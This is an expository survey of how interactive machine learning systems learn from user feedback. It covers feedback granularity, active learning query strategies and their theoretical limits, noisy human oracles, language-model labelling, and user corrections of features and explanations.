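# User feedback in interactive machine learning: how detailed it must be, and what ratings reveal about a system's performance

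## How systems learn from their users, and what it means for feedback to be coarse or fine

Many machine learning systems keep learning after people start using them, with some of the training data coming from those users. People supply such data when they flag an email as spam or give a film five stars. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, counts both among the labels that cost a developer little or nothing. Feedback can also be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, a corrected transcript or a completed questionnaire about trust. These signals differ greatly in how much they reveal about what the system did well or badly, and so in how useful they are for improving it.

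Learning from feedback runs in a loop. The system gives an output, a person responds, software turns the response into data, and a training procedure uses the data to change the model, which then produces the next output. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write the conversion from response to data as a function, φ: m → (T, r). The raw measurement, m, is something like a click or a spoken sentence. T is the target, the part of the system's behaviour the response applies to, and r is a value for that target. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has the answer as its target and, say, +1 as its value. A remark to a household robot needs more interpretation, because "that was careless" could refer to one movement or to a whole afternoon of cleaning.

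How developers can train a system on feedback depends on the form the feedback takes. They can add a corrected label to the training set and retrain the model on the larger set. A score doesn't include a right answer to copy, so developers often use scores or comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output. They then adjust the main system so that its outputs get high predicted scores.

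### Three research traditions

In active learning, the model selects the examples that a person labels. The theory goes back to work on learning from queries. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied learners that question an oracle, a source of answers that much of the theory assumes is always right. The simplest question is whether a given example belongs to the concept. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (Atlas, Cohn and Ladner, 1989) trained neural networks on examples from regions that earlier batches had left unknown, and justified this for cases where examples are very easy to collect but hard to label. In the version that Lewis and Gale introduced in 1994, the program starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, picks an example from the pool, gets a label, retrains and picks again. The person only labels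 the examples chosen by a selection rule, such as one that favours those the model is least certain about.

Interactive machine learning leaves that choice mainly to the user. Training happens in quick, small rounds in which the user sees the model's behaviour, corrects it and sees the result. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) reports that Fails and Olsen brought the term into research on human-computer interaction in 2003 with a program called Crayons, although the survey *Online Learning* (2018) cites work from 2001 with the same aim. A Crayons user painted a few strokes on an image to mark some pixels as foreground and others as background. The program trained a classifier on those pixels and showed how it now divided the whole image, and the user could then add more strokes. When the classifier failed along the edges of a hand, the user painted there next. Most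 users said they had looked for the parts the program got wrong, so they were choosing which pixels to label next, as a selection rule does in active learning.

In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the machine may start an action, a question or a correction. Amershi and colleagues describe a 1999 paper by Horvitz as formative here. Horvitz wanted to combine automated services with interfaces that people operate directly. His principles include timing those services well, leaving control with the user under severe uncertainty, and remembering recent interactions. In training, this means the person and the machine both choose examples. Cakmak and Thomaz, for instance, proposed robot learners that took some examples from the person teaching them and requested others.

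The boundaries between these methods are loose. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) sorts them by who controls the learning process, and places reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning chatbots, under interactive machine learning. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF as a process in which the learning agent sends queries to an oracle and may choose them with active learning techniques, so people often judge what the machine selects. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) goes further, stating that in human-in-the-loop systems in general, the AI stays in control of decisions and human input only guides it towards a better solution.

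Amershi and colleagues mainly wanted to persuade researchers to study the users of learning systems as closely as the algorithms. They begin with a project in which machine learning specialists grouped proteins for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, or that a cluster was too small, and the specialists went away to adjust the parameters. The specialists later developed algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting. In interactive learning, as Amershi and colleagues describe it, each update is immediate and makes a small change to one aspect of the model, so users without technical training can adjust the model by trial and error.

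Several of their other cases concern people who could respond only with a score. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people teaching a software agent gave far more positive rewards than negative ones, and Knox and Stone confirmed it. As a result, many agents designed to accumulate reward over the long run learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the task and the rewards. In another experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, users trained a simulated agent to bake a cake by dragging a mouse to give reward or punishment. They could attach the reward to an object, but were told they could not direct the agent's next action. Some rewarded an empty bowl anyway, before the agent had touched it, because they wanted the agent to pick it up. An algorithm that treats every reward as feedback on past behaviour will misinterpret such rewards. When the researchers changed the interface and the algorithm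 to accept this kind of guidance, the agent learned significantly better.

### The same errors at four levels of detail

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment on trust in which a simulated face detector draws boxes around the faces in 90 photos and gets 18 of the photos wrong. Sixty of the photos show people, and the other 30 show such things as animals or empty scenery. About half the errors are boxes around things that are not faces, and the rest are faces that have no box.

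At the coarsest level, the user gives one trust score for the whole program. Honeycutt and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with three statements, including "The system performs reliably", on a seven-point scale, and combined the answers. Three answers can add up to only 19 different totals, and the total covers all 90 photos at once.

At the next finer level, the user marks each photo right or wrong, which gives 90 separate judgements. If a photo marked wrong has no boxes, the program must have missed at least one face. If it has one box, the box may surround a clock, or the box may be correct but the program missed a second face.

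Feedback is finer still when the user edits the boxes. In one part of the experiment, participants could delete a box with a click or draw a new one with the mouse. The edited photo shows where the program went wrong and what output it should have produced.

At the finest level, the user gives a reason, for example that the program mistakes round objects for faces or misses faces in profile. People can also correct a reason that the system displays. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) used a text classifier that highlighted the five words behind each decision, and let some participants change which words were highlighted. Such feedback can reveal when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason, which coarser feedback would miss. For example, a face detector that relies on shirt collars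 may still box many faces correctly.

Feedback granularity covers two things, which Metz and colleagues distinguish. The first is how small a part of the system's behaviour one piece of feedback refers to, which in their scheme ranges from a single step, through a segment and an episode, to the system's entire behaviour. The second is how much information the feedback can give about that part, which depends on the number of values the user can choose from: two for a thumbs up or down, several for a star rating, and practically unlimited for a free correction. The two can vary independently. A thumbs up on a single word gives almost no information about a tiny target, while a long written review of a program gives a lot of information about a very large one.

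Finer feedback takes more work to give. The user of the face detector has to look at all 90 photos to mark them, including the 72 that need no correction, and drawing a box takes longer than pressing a button. The difference is much larger in some other fields. Settles reports an estimate that labelling the words in a speech recording takes about ten times as long as the recording lasts, and labelling the individual speech sounds takes 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. Besides being easier to give, coarse feedback can draw on more context. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a person who judges a whole episode sees more of the context than one who judges an isolated step. For example, it is hard to judge whether a story is coherent by rating one sentence at a time.

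### Detecting, locating and correcting

Feedback can help improve a system by detecting that something is wrong, locating the output or part of an output that is wrong, or supplying the correction. For the face detector, the four kinds of feedback compare as follows.

| What the user supplies | Detects an error | Locates it | Supplies the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trust score for the program | Possibly, against a baseline | No | No |
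| Right or wrong for each photo | Yes | To the photo | Rarely |
| A deleted or redrawn box | Yes | To a region of the photo | Yes, for that photo |
| A reason for the error | Yes | To a suspected cause | In part, and perhaps for similar photos too |

The trust score is the clearest case of a signal that may help detect a problem but is useless for anything else. A score of 4.5 out of 7 means little alone, but a developer could take a fall from 5.5 after an update as a sign that the update did harm, provided that trust follows accuracy, which is an empirical question. Even if trust followed accuracy perfectly, and the developer could tell from the score that exactly 18 of 90 photos were wrong, the score would not show which 18. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to pick them, and the score fits all of them equally well. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output or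 which decision deserves the praise or blame in a score, and it gets harder as the target gets larger.

Angluin proved that a yes-or-no verdict on a whole rule can be correct every time and still be nearly useless for finding what is wrong with the rule. In one of her cases, the learner has to find a hidden rule that sets requirements on n yes-or-no properties, such as "the first is true and the third is false". The learner proposes a complete rule and an oracle judges it. If the oracle answers only yes or no, the learner needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. If each "no" comes with a counterexample, an example that the proposed rule classifies wrongly, at most 2n + 1 proposals are enough. For 20 properties, that means at least 1,048,575 queries without counterexamples and at most 41 with them. Letting the learner also ask for labels on single examples of its choice does not lower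 the larger number, because in the hardest cases only one combination of properties satisfies the rule, and a "no" to any other combination rules out very little. These are worst-case results with an oracle that never errs, so they do not predict how many ratings a real product would need.

In simple tasks, locating an error is more often enough to correct it. A spam filter has only two possible answers, so a user who marks one as wrong has also supplied the right one. The more possible outputs a system has, the less a "wrong" reveals about the correct output. A face detector can place a box almost anywhere in a photo, and a chatbot can write practically any text.

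### Explicit and implicit feedback

All the feedback in the face-detector example so far is explicit, meaning that people give it on purpose. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from what people do or say while pursuing their own task. If the detector sorted a family's photo album, a user who searched for pictures of people and then added a missing one by hand would reveal a probable error without meaning to report it. Amershi and colleagues exclude such signals from their account of interactive machine learning, which covers only people who consciously try to improve the system.

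In the scheme of Metz and colleagues, explicit feedback can be trivial to convert into data, since a slider position is already a number. Implicit feedback needs a further model to interpret it, such as a classifier that rates the sentiment of a spoken comment as −1, 0 or +1, and that model can be wrong. Metz and colleagues therefore count spoken comments in general as implicit, whereas *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes language feedback as explicit because the speaker means to give it. If the speaker's purpose is the test, "I was not satisfied with that", said to a robot as a comment on its work, is explicit however much processing it needs.

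Missing ratings raise a similar problem. People usually give a rating when the system asks for one, whatever the output was like. When rating is optional, they tend to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when the answer was very good or very bad. Metz and colleagues therefore advise designers to weigh unrequested ratings differently from requested ones. They also note that a missing response can count as quiet agreement. It could equally come from someone who never looked at the answer.

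Implicit signals are plentiful because users produce them anyway, and they can be fine-grained, as when a search engine records a click on one result among ten. However, they do not always replace deliberate feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a system by Middleton and colleagues that recommended research papers based on what similar users had read. The system worked, but its recommendations improved significantly once users stated which topics interested them.

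## Active learning: asking for labels on chosen examples

Deliberate feedback takes people time, and active learning tries to spend that time on the examples from which a model can learn most. Suppose a company wants to sort customers' messages into three folders (billing, technical and other) and has 10,000 old messages without labels. The usual procedure, which Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, sets out in a few lines of pseudocode, would run as follows:

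1. An employee labels a few messages picked at random, and the program trains a classifier on them.
2. The classifier gives each unlabelled message a probability for each folder, and a formula turns these probabilities into an estimate of how useful a label would be.
3. The program asks the employee about the message with the best score, retrains the classifier with the answer and goes back to step 2.

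Settles illustrates the possible gain with 400 artificial data points from two overlapping groups. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points got 70% of the others right, and one trained on 30 actively chosen points got 90%. Most of the random points lay far from the border between the groups, so their labels did little to locate it. On a real task, distinguishing posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with active selection and 73% without.

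### Scoring the unlabelled examples

The most common approach is uncertainty sampling, in which the program requests a label for the example on which the model's prediction is least certain. Uncertainty has three standard measures. In their definitions, P(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for example x, and y₁ and y₂ are the most and second most probable labels.

- Least confidence picks the example with the largest 1 − P(y₁|x).
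- Margin sampling picks the one with the smallest P(y₁|x) − P(y₂|x).
- Entropy sampling picks the one with the largest −Σ P(y|x) log₂ P(y|x), where the sum runs over all labels.

The three can disagree. Here are three invented messages with their scores.

| Message | Billing | Technical | Other | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
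| B | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.37 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.48 |

Least confidence ranks the three examples B, A, C, because B's best guess has the lowest probability. Margin sampling ranks them A, B, C, because A's top two folders have nearly equal probabilities. Entropy sampling ranks them C, B, A, because all three folders are plausible for C, while A is almost certainly not in "other". With only two possible labels, all three rules pick the same example, the one whose label probabilities are closest to 0.5.

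Query by committee, which Seung and colleagues introduced in 1992, trains several models on the same labels. The models end up different, and each votes on every unlabelled example. The program asks about the example that splits the vote most evenly. One way to measure the split is the entropy of the vote shares. With four models and two labels, a 2–2 split scores 1, a 3–1 split about 0.81 and a unanimous vote 0. The method is based on the version space, the set of all classifiers that fit the labels collected so far. If an example divides that set evenly, either label will eliminate about half of the classifiers.

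Both approaches can waste questions on unusual examples. The model may be very uncertain about a message in a language that no other customer uses, but the label will help it classify few other messages. Density weighting corrects for this by multiplying an example's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. A more direct method estimates how much each possible label would reduce the model's future errors. To choose one question about the company's 10,000 messages, this method requires retraining the model 30,000 times, once for each possible label of each message.

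### Why choosing helps

The benefit of choosing which examples to label is easiest to calculate for a rule with a single cut-off. Suppose a user finds summaries above a certain length too long, and a program must learn that length from the answers "fine" and "too long". Let ε be the share of summaries that the program may still misjudge.

If the program asks about random summaries, it needs about 1/ε labels, or about 100 for ε = 0.01. The labels show that the cut-off lies between the longest "fine" summary and the shortest "too long" one. With m random labels, on the order of 1/m of all summaries fall between those two lengths.

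Now suppose the program collects 100 unlabeled summaries and sorts them by length. Their labels must be a run of "fine" followed by a run of "too long", so the switch can fall in 101 places, counting the two ends. The program asks for the label of a summary in the middle, and the answer rules out about half of those places. It then asks about the middle of what remains. In the worst case, the number of possible places falls from 101 to 51, 26, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so seven answers are enough to determine all 100 labels.

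In general, this takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. As Dasgupta points out, a task that needs a million random labels needs only about 20 chosen ones. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of random labels needed but adds only one chosen label.

### When the advantage disappears

Active learning saves labels only if some questions eliminate many possibilities at once, and some tasks have no such questions. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) repeats an example from earlier work by Dasgupta about half-spaces, which are classifiers that label an example positive if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a cut-off. Geometrically, the classifier makes a flat cut through the space of examples. If the examples are spread over a sphere, a flat cut can separate any one of them from the rest. A learner that has to find out whether all of them are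 negative, or all but one, must ask about every point, because a "negative" rules out only that point as the positive one, as in Angluin's hardest cases. With 1/ε points, that takes 1/ε labels, and random labelling needs only slightly more. The paper also shows that the problem can remain even if every cut leaves a clear gap between the two classes.

The advantage also shrinks when no available classifier gets everything right. Let ν be the error rate of the best one, and let d measure how complex the classifiers are. In the results that Dasgupta surveys, getting within a small ε of ν can take on the order of dν/ε² labels on random examples, and any active learner may need on the order of dν²/ε². If the best classifier errs on 5% of examples, choosing the examples to label can still cut the number of labels by a factor of about 20. But both numbers quadruple each time ε halves, so active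 learning no longer gives an exponential saving.

A poor selection rule can make the final model worse. Dasgupta describes data on a line, with 45% of examples in a group at each end and two groups of 5% each in between. A small random sample will probably come only from the ends. The first cut-off then falls inside one of the small groups. Since the most uncertain examples are always next to the cut-off, the program requests all further labels from that group and mislabels the whole of the other small group. It settles on a cut-off with 5% error, although another has only 2.5%, and more labels won't correct this.

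A method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner avoids this trap when some classifier is perfect. It takes examples one at a time and asks for a label whenever any two classifiers in the version space disagree on the example. This caution sometimes wastes labels. Gonen and colleagues construct a pool on which this method needs exponentially more labels than one that always picks the example whose label would split the version space most evenly.

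### Asking people to compare two examples

The type of question matters as well as the choice of example. If a program could ask any yes-or-no question, it could halve the number of possible classifiers with each answer, but people could not answer most such questions. Settles describes an experiment in which Baum and Lang let a program compose its own images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many of the images contained no recognisable character.

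However, people can often compare things. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, studied learners that can ask which of two films a person liked more, as well as whether they liked a given film. In their model, a function f gives every example a score, and the label is positive if the score is at least zero. In a comparison query, the learner asks whether f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂).

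Their simplest algorithm handles points on a plane that a straight line divides into positive and negative. In the worst case, a learner that can only ask for labels has to ask about essentially every point. With comparisons, the learner repeats these steps:

1. It picks 30 unlabelled points at random and asks for their labels.
2. It uses at most 30 comparisons to find the positive point closest to the dividing line, q, and the closest negative point.
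3. It draws the smallest convex shape around the positive points and takes q's two neighbours on the edge of that shape, p and r.
4. It labels as positive every point inside the angle at q between the directions to p and r, and does the same for the negative side.

The labels in the last step are always correct. Since p and r both score at least as high as q, moving from q towards either of them, or in any combination of the two directions, never lowers the score. Each round has at least a one-half chance of labelling at least half of the remaining points. For a million points, this means about 40 rounds on average, or at most about 2,400 questions.

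With three or more dimensions, comparisons are not always enough. Kane and colleagues prove that for some sets of n points in three-dimensional space, a learner needs on the order of n questions even with comparisons. The proof uses half-spaces that all rank the points in the same order, so the learner cannot use comparisons to tell which half-space is true and must ask for labels one by one.

Either of two assumptions restores the saving, so that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of points. If each point fits in B bits, about B log n questions are enough, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. If a gap of at least γ separates the points from the boundary, the number is about d log(ρ/γ) log n, where d is the number of dimensions and ρ is the distance of the farthest point from the origin. Because this second number also grows with d, the learner may again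 need n questions when there are about as many dimensions as points, even if the gap is wide.

### Why a score for the whole system cannot serve as an answer

Labels and comparisons both concern identified examples. Kane and colleagues call a question t-local if its answer depends only on the scores of t particular examples, so a label query is 1-local and a comparison is 2-local. Even some questions about long lists lead back to a single example. In one type that Balcan and Hanneke studied, the learner shows a person a list of examples with proposed labels, and the person either confirms the whole list or points out a mistake. (Learners can also ask about features, such as whether a certain word matters.)

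The active learning loop needs answers about specific examples, both to retrain and to choose questions. When the program retrains, it adds a pair (x, y) to the training set, or a constraint on two known examples if the answer was a comparison. When it selects a question, it ranks the examples by how useful an answer about each would be. The question "How reliable is this system, from 1 to 7?" is not about any particular message, so its answer gives the program no label to add to the training set. The question is also the same for every message, so the program cannot rank messages by how useful the answer would be.

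A program could get around this by changing its own output between questions. If someone told it exactly how many of 100 messages it had put in the wrong folder, it could move one message, ask for the new total and see whether the move had helped. But this is a slow way of asking about one message, and it works only if the total is exact. A person who rates a system on a seven-point scale from a general impression is very unlikely to change the rating because one message in 100 has moved.

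### Wrong and tired oracles

People are less reliable than the oracles of the theory, and choosing questions efficiently can make a single mistake more costly.

Suppose that, of the same 100 summaries, all those after the 25th are too long for the user. The program asks about the 50th, and the user carelessly answers "fine". All the remaining questions will concern longer summaries. The user correctly calls each of these too long, so the program concludes that the switch comes right after the 50th and labels 25 summaries wrongly. If the user had labelled all 100 summaries and made the same slip, the other 99 labels would have outweighed it.

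Asking the same question again helps if the errors are random. If a user gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong only about 2.8% of the time, though the user does three times the work. But errors tend to cluster on difficult examples, which are the ones uncertainty sampling selects. Errors in comparisons also tend to cluster on difficult cases. Kane and colleagues assume error-free answers and suggest, for future work, a model in which a person picks x₁ over x₂ with probability f(x₁)/(f(x₁) + f(x₂)) when both scores are positive. Under this model, the person would be right 99% of the time with scores of 1,000 and 10, but only about half the time with scores of 1.001 and 1.0001.

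Other researchers have built more realistic oracles for their simulations. Tegen et al., in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, describe one by Du and colleagues whose error rate depends on the example, and one by Huang and colleagues that gives no answer until it has seen enough examples to determine one.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) lists another assumption behind the standard loop, that every example has one true label. But on some tasks, people disagree about the label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had people label German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. Two annotators agreed over 90% of the time on the clearest topics but only 56–69% of the time on the more contested ones, where repeating the question would not settle the disagreement.

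However, the wording of the question made a large difference to agreement. In a pilot study that asked for a single overall judgement, agreement was only 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement on these two questions was between 0.43 and 0.59 on a similar scale, depending on the question and the batch of comments.

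People also get tired, so their error rate may change during a session, and a program that shows them one hard case after another could make this worse. Most experiments on active learning would miss such effects because researchers usually collect the labels beforehand and reveal each one when the program requests it, as Hakimi and colleagues did. This method also leaves out the burden on a user who is interrupted while busy with something else.

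### Active learning now that language models can label

Specialists in language technology regularly use active learning, although many avoid it. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people in the field between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 120 who had used some computational method to cope with a shortage of labels, 63 had used active learning. This may overstate its popularity, because the researchers had invited 601 people who had published on active learning. In a 2009 survey, only 20% had used it to support labelling, but the two samples are too different for a strict comparison.

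Thirty-three respondents described a recent project with human annotators. Uncertainty sampling was by far the most common strategy, and only two projects used a model with a billion parameters or more. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but only 67% said that active learning itself had been effective. Most would use active learning again. More than half were willing to wait as long as a day between rounds of labelling, which is much longer than the wait in interactive machine learning.

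Among respondents who had never used active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setting it up to be too much work and 14% doubted that it worked. Romberg and colleagues add that nobody can reliably estimate the savings before a project starts. Respondents most often predicted that language models would do some of the labelling in the future, but none of the reported projects worked that way yet.

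*From Selection to Generation*, a 2025 survey by Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, describes how language models can be used in every role in the active learning loop. They can label the first batch, so that the program has some labels to start with, and they can pick examples from the pool or write new ones. They can also replace the human annotator or share the work. In one arrangement, a language model labels everything, a second program checks the quality of the labels, and people redo the doubtful ones. The budget then has to pay for the text the language model reads and writes, as well as cover people's time.

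Xia and colleagues warn that small changes to the prompt can alter a language model's labels, and that a model labelling text written by a language model may reinforce its own biases.

How well this works depends heavily on the language model. *DALL* (2026) cites experiments in which small models trained by active learning outperformed GPT-3.5's labels after experts had labelled a small amount of data. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) reports that labels from a single model are often too poor for practical use, but that several small models combined performed about as well as human annotators.

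Hakimi and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.2. They trained four small classifiers on the TikTok comments, using either 530 actively chosen human labels, which cost $44, or about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28. The GPT-5.2 labels gave clearly better results on three of the classifiers and similar results on the fourth. On the same three, they also gave better results than 3,800 human labels that cost $316.

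In that study, none of the four selection strategies reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or from a language model, although entropy sampling was usually slightly ahead. One likely reason is that another language model had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, so active learning may help more on an unfiltered pool.

Classifiers trained on labels from language models were also more often highly confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. In a system that sends its least certain cases to people, more of the errors would therefore escape review.

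Hakimi and colleagues still relied on people to judge the test set, because they needed those judgements to decide which classifier was better. For many kinds of user feedback, the person's answer is even harder to replace. A language model may be able to classify a comment as hostile, but whether a summary is too long depends on the user, and a program's guess can only be checked against what that user says or does.

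## Correcting outputs, features and explanations

In active learning, the program selects examples and a person labels them. People who notice an error can often give more information than a label, such as which part of an image the program got wrong or which word caused the mistake. Users give such feedback readily, but building training procedures that can use it has been harder.

### Correcting outputs in quick rounds

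Users of the image tool Crayons correct it by painting over pixels it has misclassified, and the tool relies on fast retraining. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen wanted it to retrain within one to three seconds, although users could easily paint 100,000 pixels and the program computed about 175 features for each.

Fails and Olsen chose decision trees, which classify a pixel through a series of tests, such as whether its red value is above 120. A standard algorithm searches all of a feature's values for the best cut-off. Crayons tries only the middle fifth, which produces a somewhat worse classifier much sooner. Fails and Olsen accepted this because users could quickly paint over the extra mistakes.

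In a small test, five people with brief training built classifiers for four tasks. They worked until a classifier agreed with the researchers' marking on 98% of pixels. The laser-spot classifier took 39 seconds on average and the skin classifier just over five minutes, and nobody needed more than seven minutes. People who painted a little before checking the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot between checks.

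The researchers measured the 98% on the training images, so it does not show how well the classifiers would do on new ones. Such corrections cannot give the program a feature it lacks. Crayons had no features for shape, so it could not learn to tell one hand gesture from another, however many pixels the user corrected.

### What users suggest when they can say anything

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, let people comment freely on features. Two standard algorithms sorted 122 emails from the energy company Enron into four folders. The researchers printed each email with the predicted folder and an explanation, which was the rule the program had applied, a list of words that counted for and against the folder, or a similar email from the training set. Thirteen students without a computer science background corrected the folders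 and suggested improvements, thinking aloud and writing on the printouts.

The students produced 331 suggestions and criticisms.

| Suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in company news |
| Adjust a word's weight | 12% | Put "payroll" ahead of "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine words | 5% | Treat a first and last name as a unit |
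| Use relations | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Allow rules that contain "not" |

Existing algorithms could take in new words, new weights and simple combinations without major changes. But many suggestions relied on knowledge the program did not have. A suggestion to look for last names, for example, works only if the program can recognise them. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that 27% of the suggestions were usable because they needed only knowledge of English that a program could get from dictionaries or large collections of text. Another 24% also needed common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" is a likely word in a job application. The rest would have required new research. Language models now contain much of this knowledge, so the usable share would probably be higher today.

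The form of the explanation influenced what people suggested. Lists of words prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, while similar emails prompted 63% of those about combining words. Explanations could also mislead people into correcting faults that the model did not have. One student complained that the program had relied on the single word "points", but it had used every word in the email. The explanation displayed only the most important words that the two emails shared.

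The students were not always right either. They disagreed with the program on 28% of the emails. Judged by where the original owner had filed each message, they were right on 22% of all the emails and wrong on 6%.

The next experiment put such feedback into a working program. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, had 43 students sort emails for up to 40 minutes, and obtained usable records from 30 of them. The students could change an email's folder, add or delete keywords, and raise a keyword's weight. The researchers had first tried turning such edits into constraints on the classifier, but accuracy fell or barely improved. Some constraints had no effect because the classifier already satisfied them, and others forced it into poor settings. The new method used the keywords to label more emails:

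1. For each folder, the program collects the words that the user has added or reweighted, with weights of up to 2.
2. It scores every unlabelled email for every folder by adding up the weights of the folder's words that appear in the email.
3. It calculates how far the best folder's score exceeds the second best.
4. It takes the ten emails with the largest gaps, labels them with their best folders and adds them to the training set.

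For 60% of the students, the resulting classifier was more accurate on 1,051 other emails than one trained only on their folder choices. But across all 30 students, keywords raised mean accuracy only from about 28% to 30%. Individual results ranged from a gain of 45 percentage points to a loss of 47.

Much of this variation came from the small training set. In one student's case, the classifier recognised many emails from a folder called Systems after 50 training examples and almost none after the 51st. Accuracy steadied only after about 70 examples. With fewer examples, any new information could destabilise the classifier, although the researchers had expected keywords to help most at that stage.

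### Editing the weights behind a decision

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, a method that changes the model more directly. The program explains each prediction, and the user corrects the explanation. The prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. One panel shows the words that led to a prediction, with larger type for words more strongly associated with one folder than the other. Another lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

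The classifier, a type called naive Bayes, estimates how likely each word w is to appear in each folder c:

Pr(w|c) = (p(w,c) + F(w,c)) / Σ (p(x,c) + F(x,c))

Here F(w,c) is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sum runs over all the words x that the classifier uses. p(w,c) is normally 1 and prevents a word that has not yet appeared from having zero probability. To classify a message, the program multiplies the probabilities of its words, takes the folders' sizes into account and picks the folder with the higher result.

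Dragging a bar upwards increases p(w,c), which is like adding imaginary occurrences of the word. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, each with p set to 1, and they occur 40 times in total in each folder's training messages. If "goalie" occurs once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, its probabilities are 2/50 and 1/50, so it favours hockey by 2 to 1. If the user raises its p for hockey to 7, the effect is the same as six more occurrences in hockey messages. The first probability becomes 8/56, and the word favours hockey by about 7 to 1. As labelled messages accumulate, the program rescales p in proportion to F so that real occurrences do not outweigh the user's edit.

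Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people, who had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version that accepted only labels. The researchers measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages that belong in a folder and puts few others there. The average F1 was 0.85 with the full program and 0.77 with labels alone, even though people using the full program labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group. Each action with the full program also improved the classifier about twice as much as an action with the labels-only version.

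But the group that could only give labels was handicapped because its classifiers used just ten automatically chosen words. The researchers later retrained everyone's classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages, ignoring the edits. The group that had only given labels then scored higher, with 0.94 against 0.87. Even for the people who had edited words, classifiers trained on their labels and the full vocabulary did slightly better than their edited ones. Editing therefore seems most useful when there are few messages to label. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to file a colleague's emails about hockey separately from those about work. By the time she has received enough of them to train a classifier, the hockey season may be over.

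People who used the full program also understood it better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, compared with 10.4 for the others. They learned which words mattered, but most missed the role of folder size, even though the program displayed it with every prediction.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

The engineer's emails also illustrate how a correct answer may hide a fault. Suppose her program learns from ten sports messages and ten project messages, and sorts messages by whichever single clue makes the fewest mistakes. Of the ten sports messages, nine are from her colleague Bob and eight mention hockey. No project message is from Bob or mentions hockey. The rule "sports if it is from Bob" makes one mistake and "sports if it mentions hockey" makes two, so the program adopts the rule about Bob.

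Bob now writes about tonight's hockey game, and the program correctly files the message under sports. If the engineer marks this as right, the program gains another example that fits both rules. The rule about Bob still makes one mistake, and the rule about hockey still makes two, so when Bob writes about the project budget the next day, the program files his message under sports.

Teso and Kersting proposed a remedy, explanatory interactive learning, in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). Their method, CAIPI, adds explanations to the active learning loop:

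1. The program selects an unlabelled example, predicts its label and displays the features that most influenced the prediction. A separate explanation method finds these features, for instance by removing words and recording how the prediction changes, so CAIPI works with many types of model.
2. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, the user marks the features that should not have counted.
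3. The program makes copies of the example in which it changes the marked features but keeps the label.
4. It adds these counterexamples to the training set and retrains the model.

The engineer would confirm "sports" but mark the sender as irrelevant. The program might then make five copies of the message with other senders, all labelled "sports". The rule about Bob gets all five wrong, for a total of six mistakes, while the rule about hockey still makes two. The program therefore switches to the hockey rule and puts Bob's message about the budget in the right folder.

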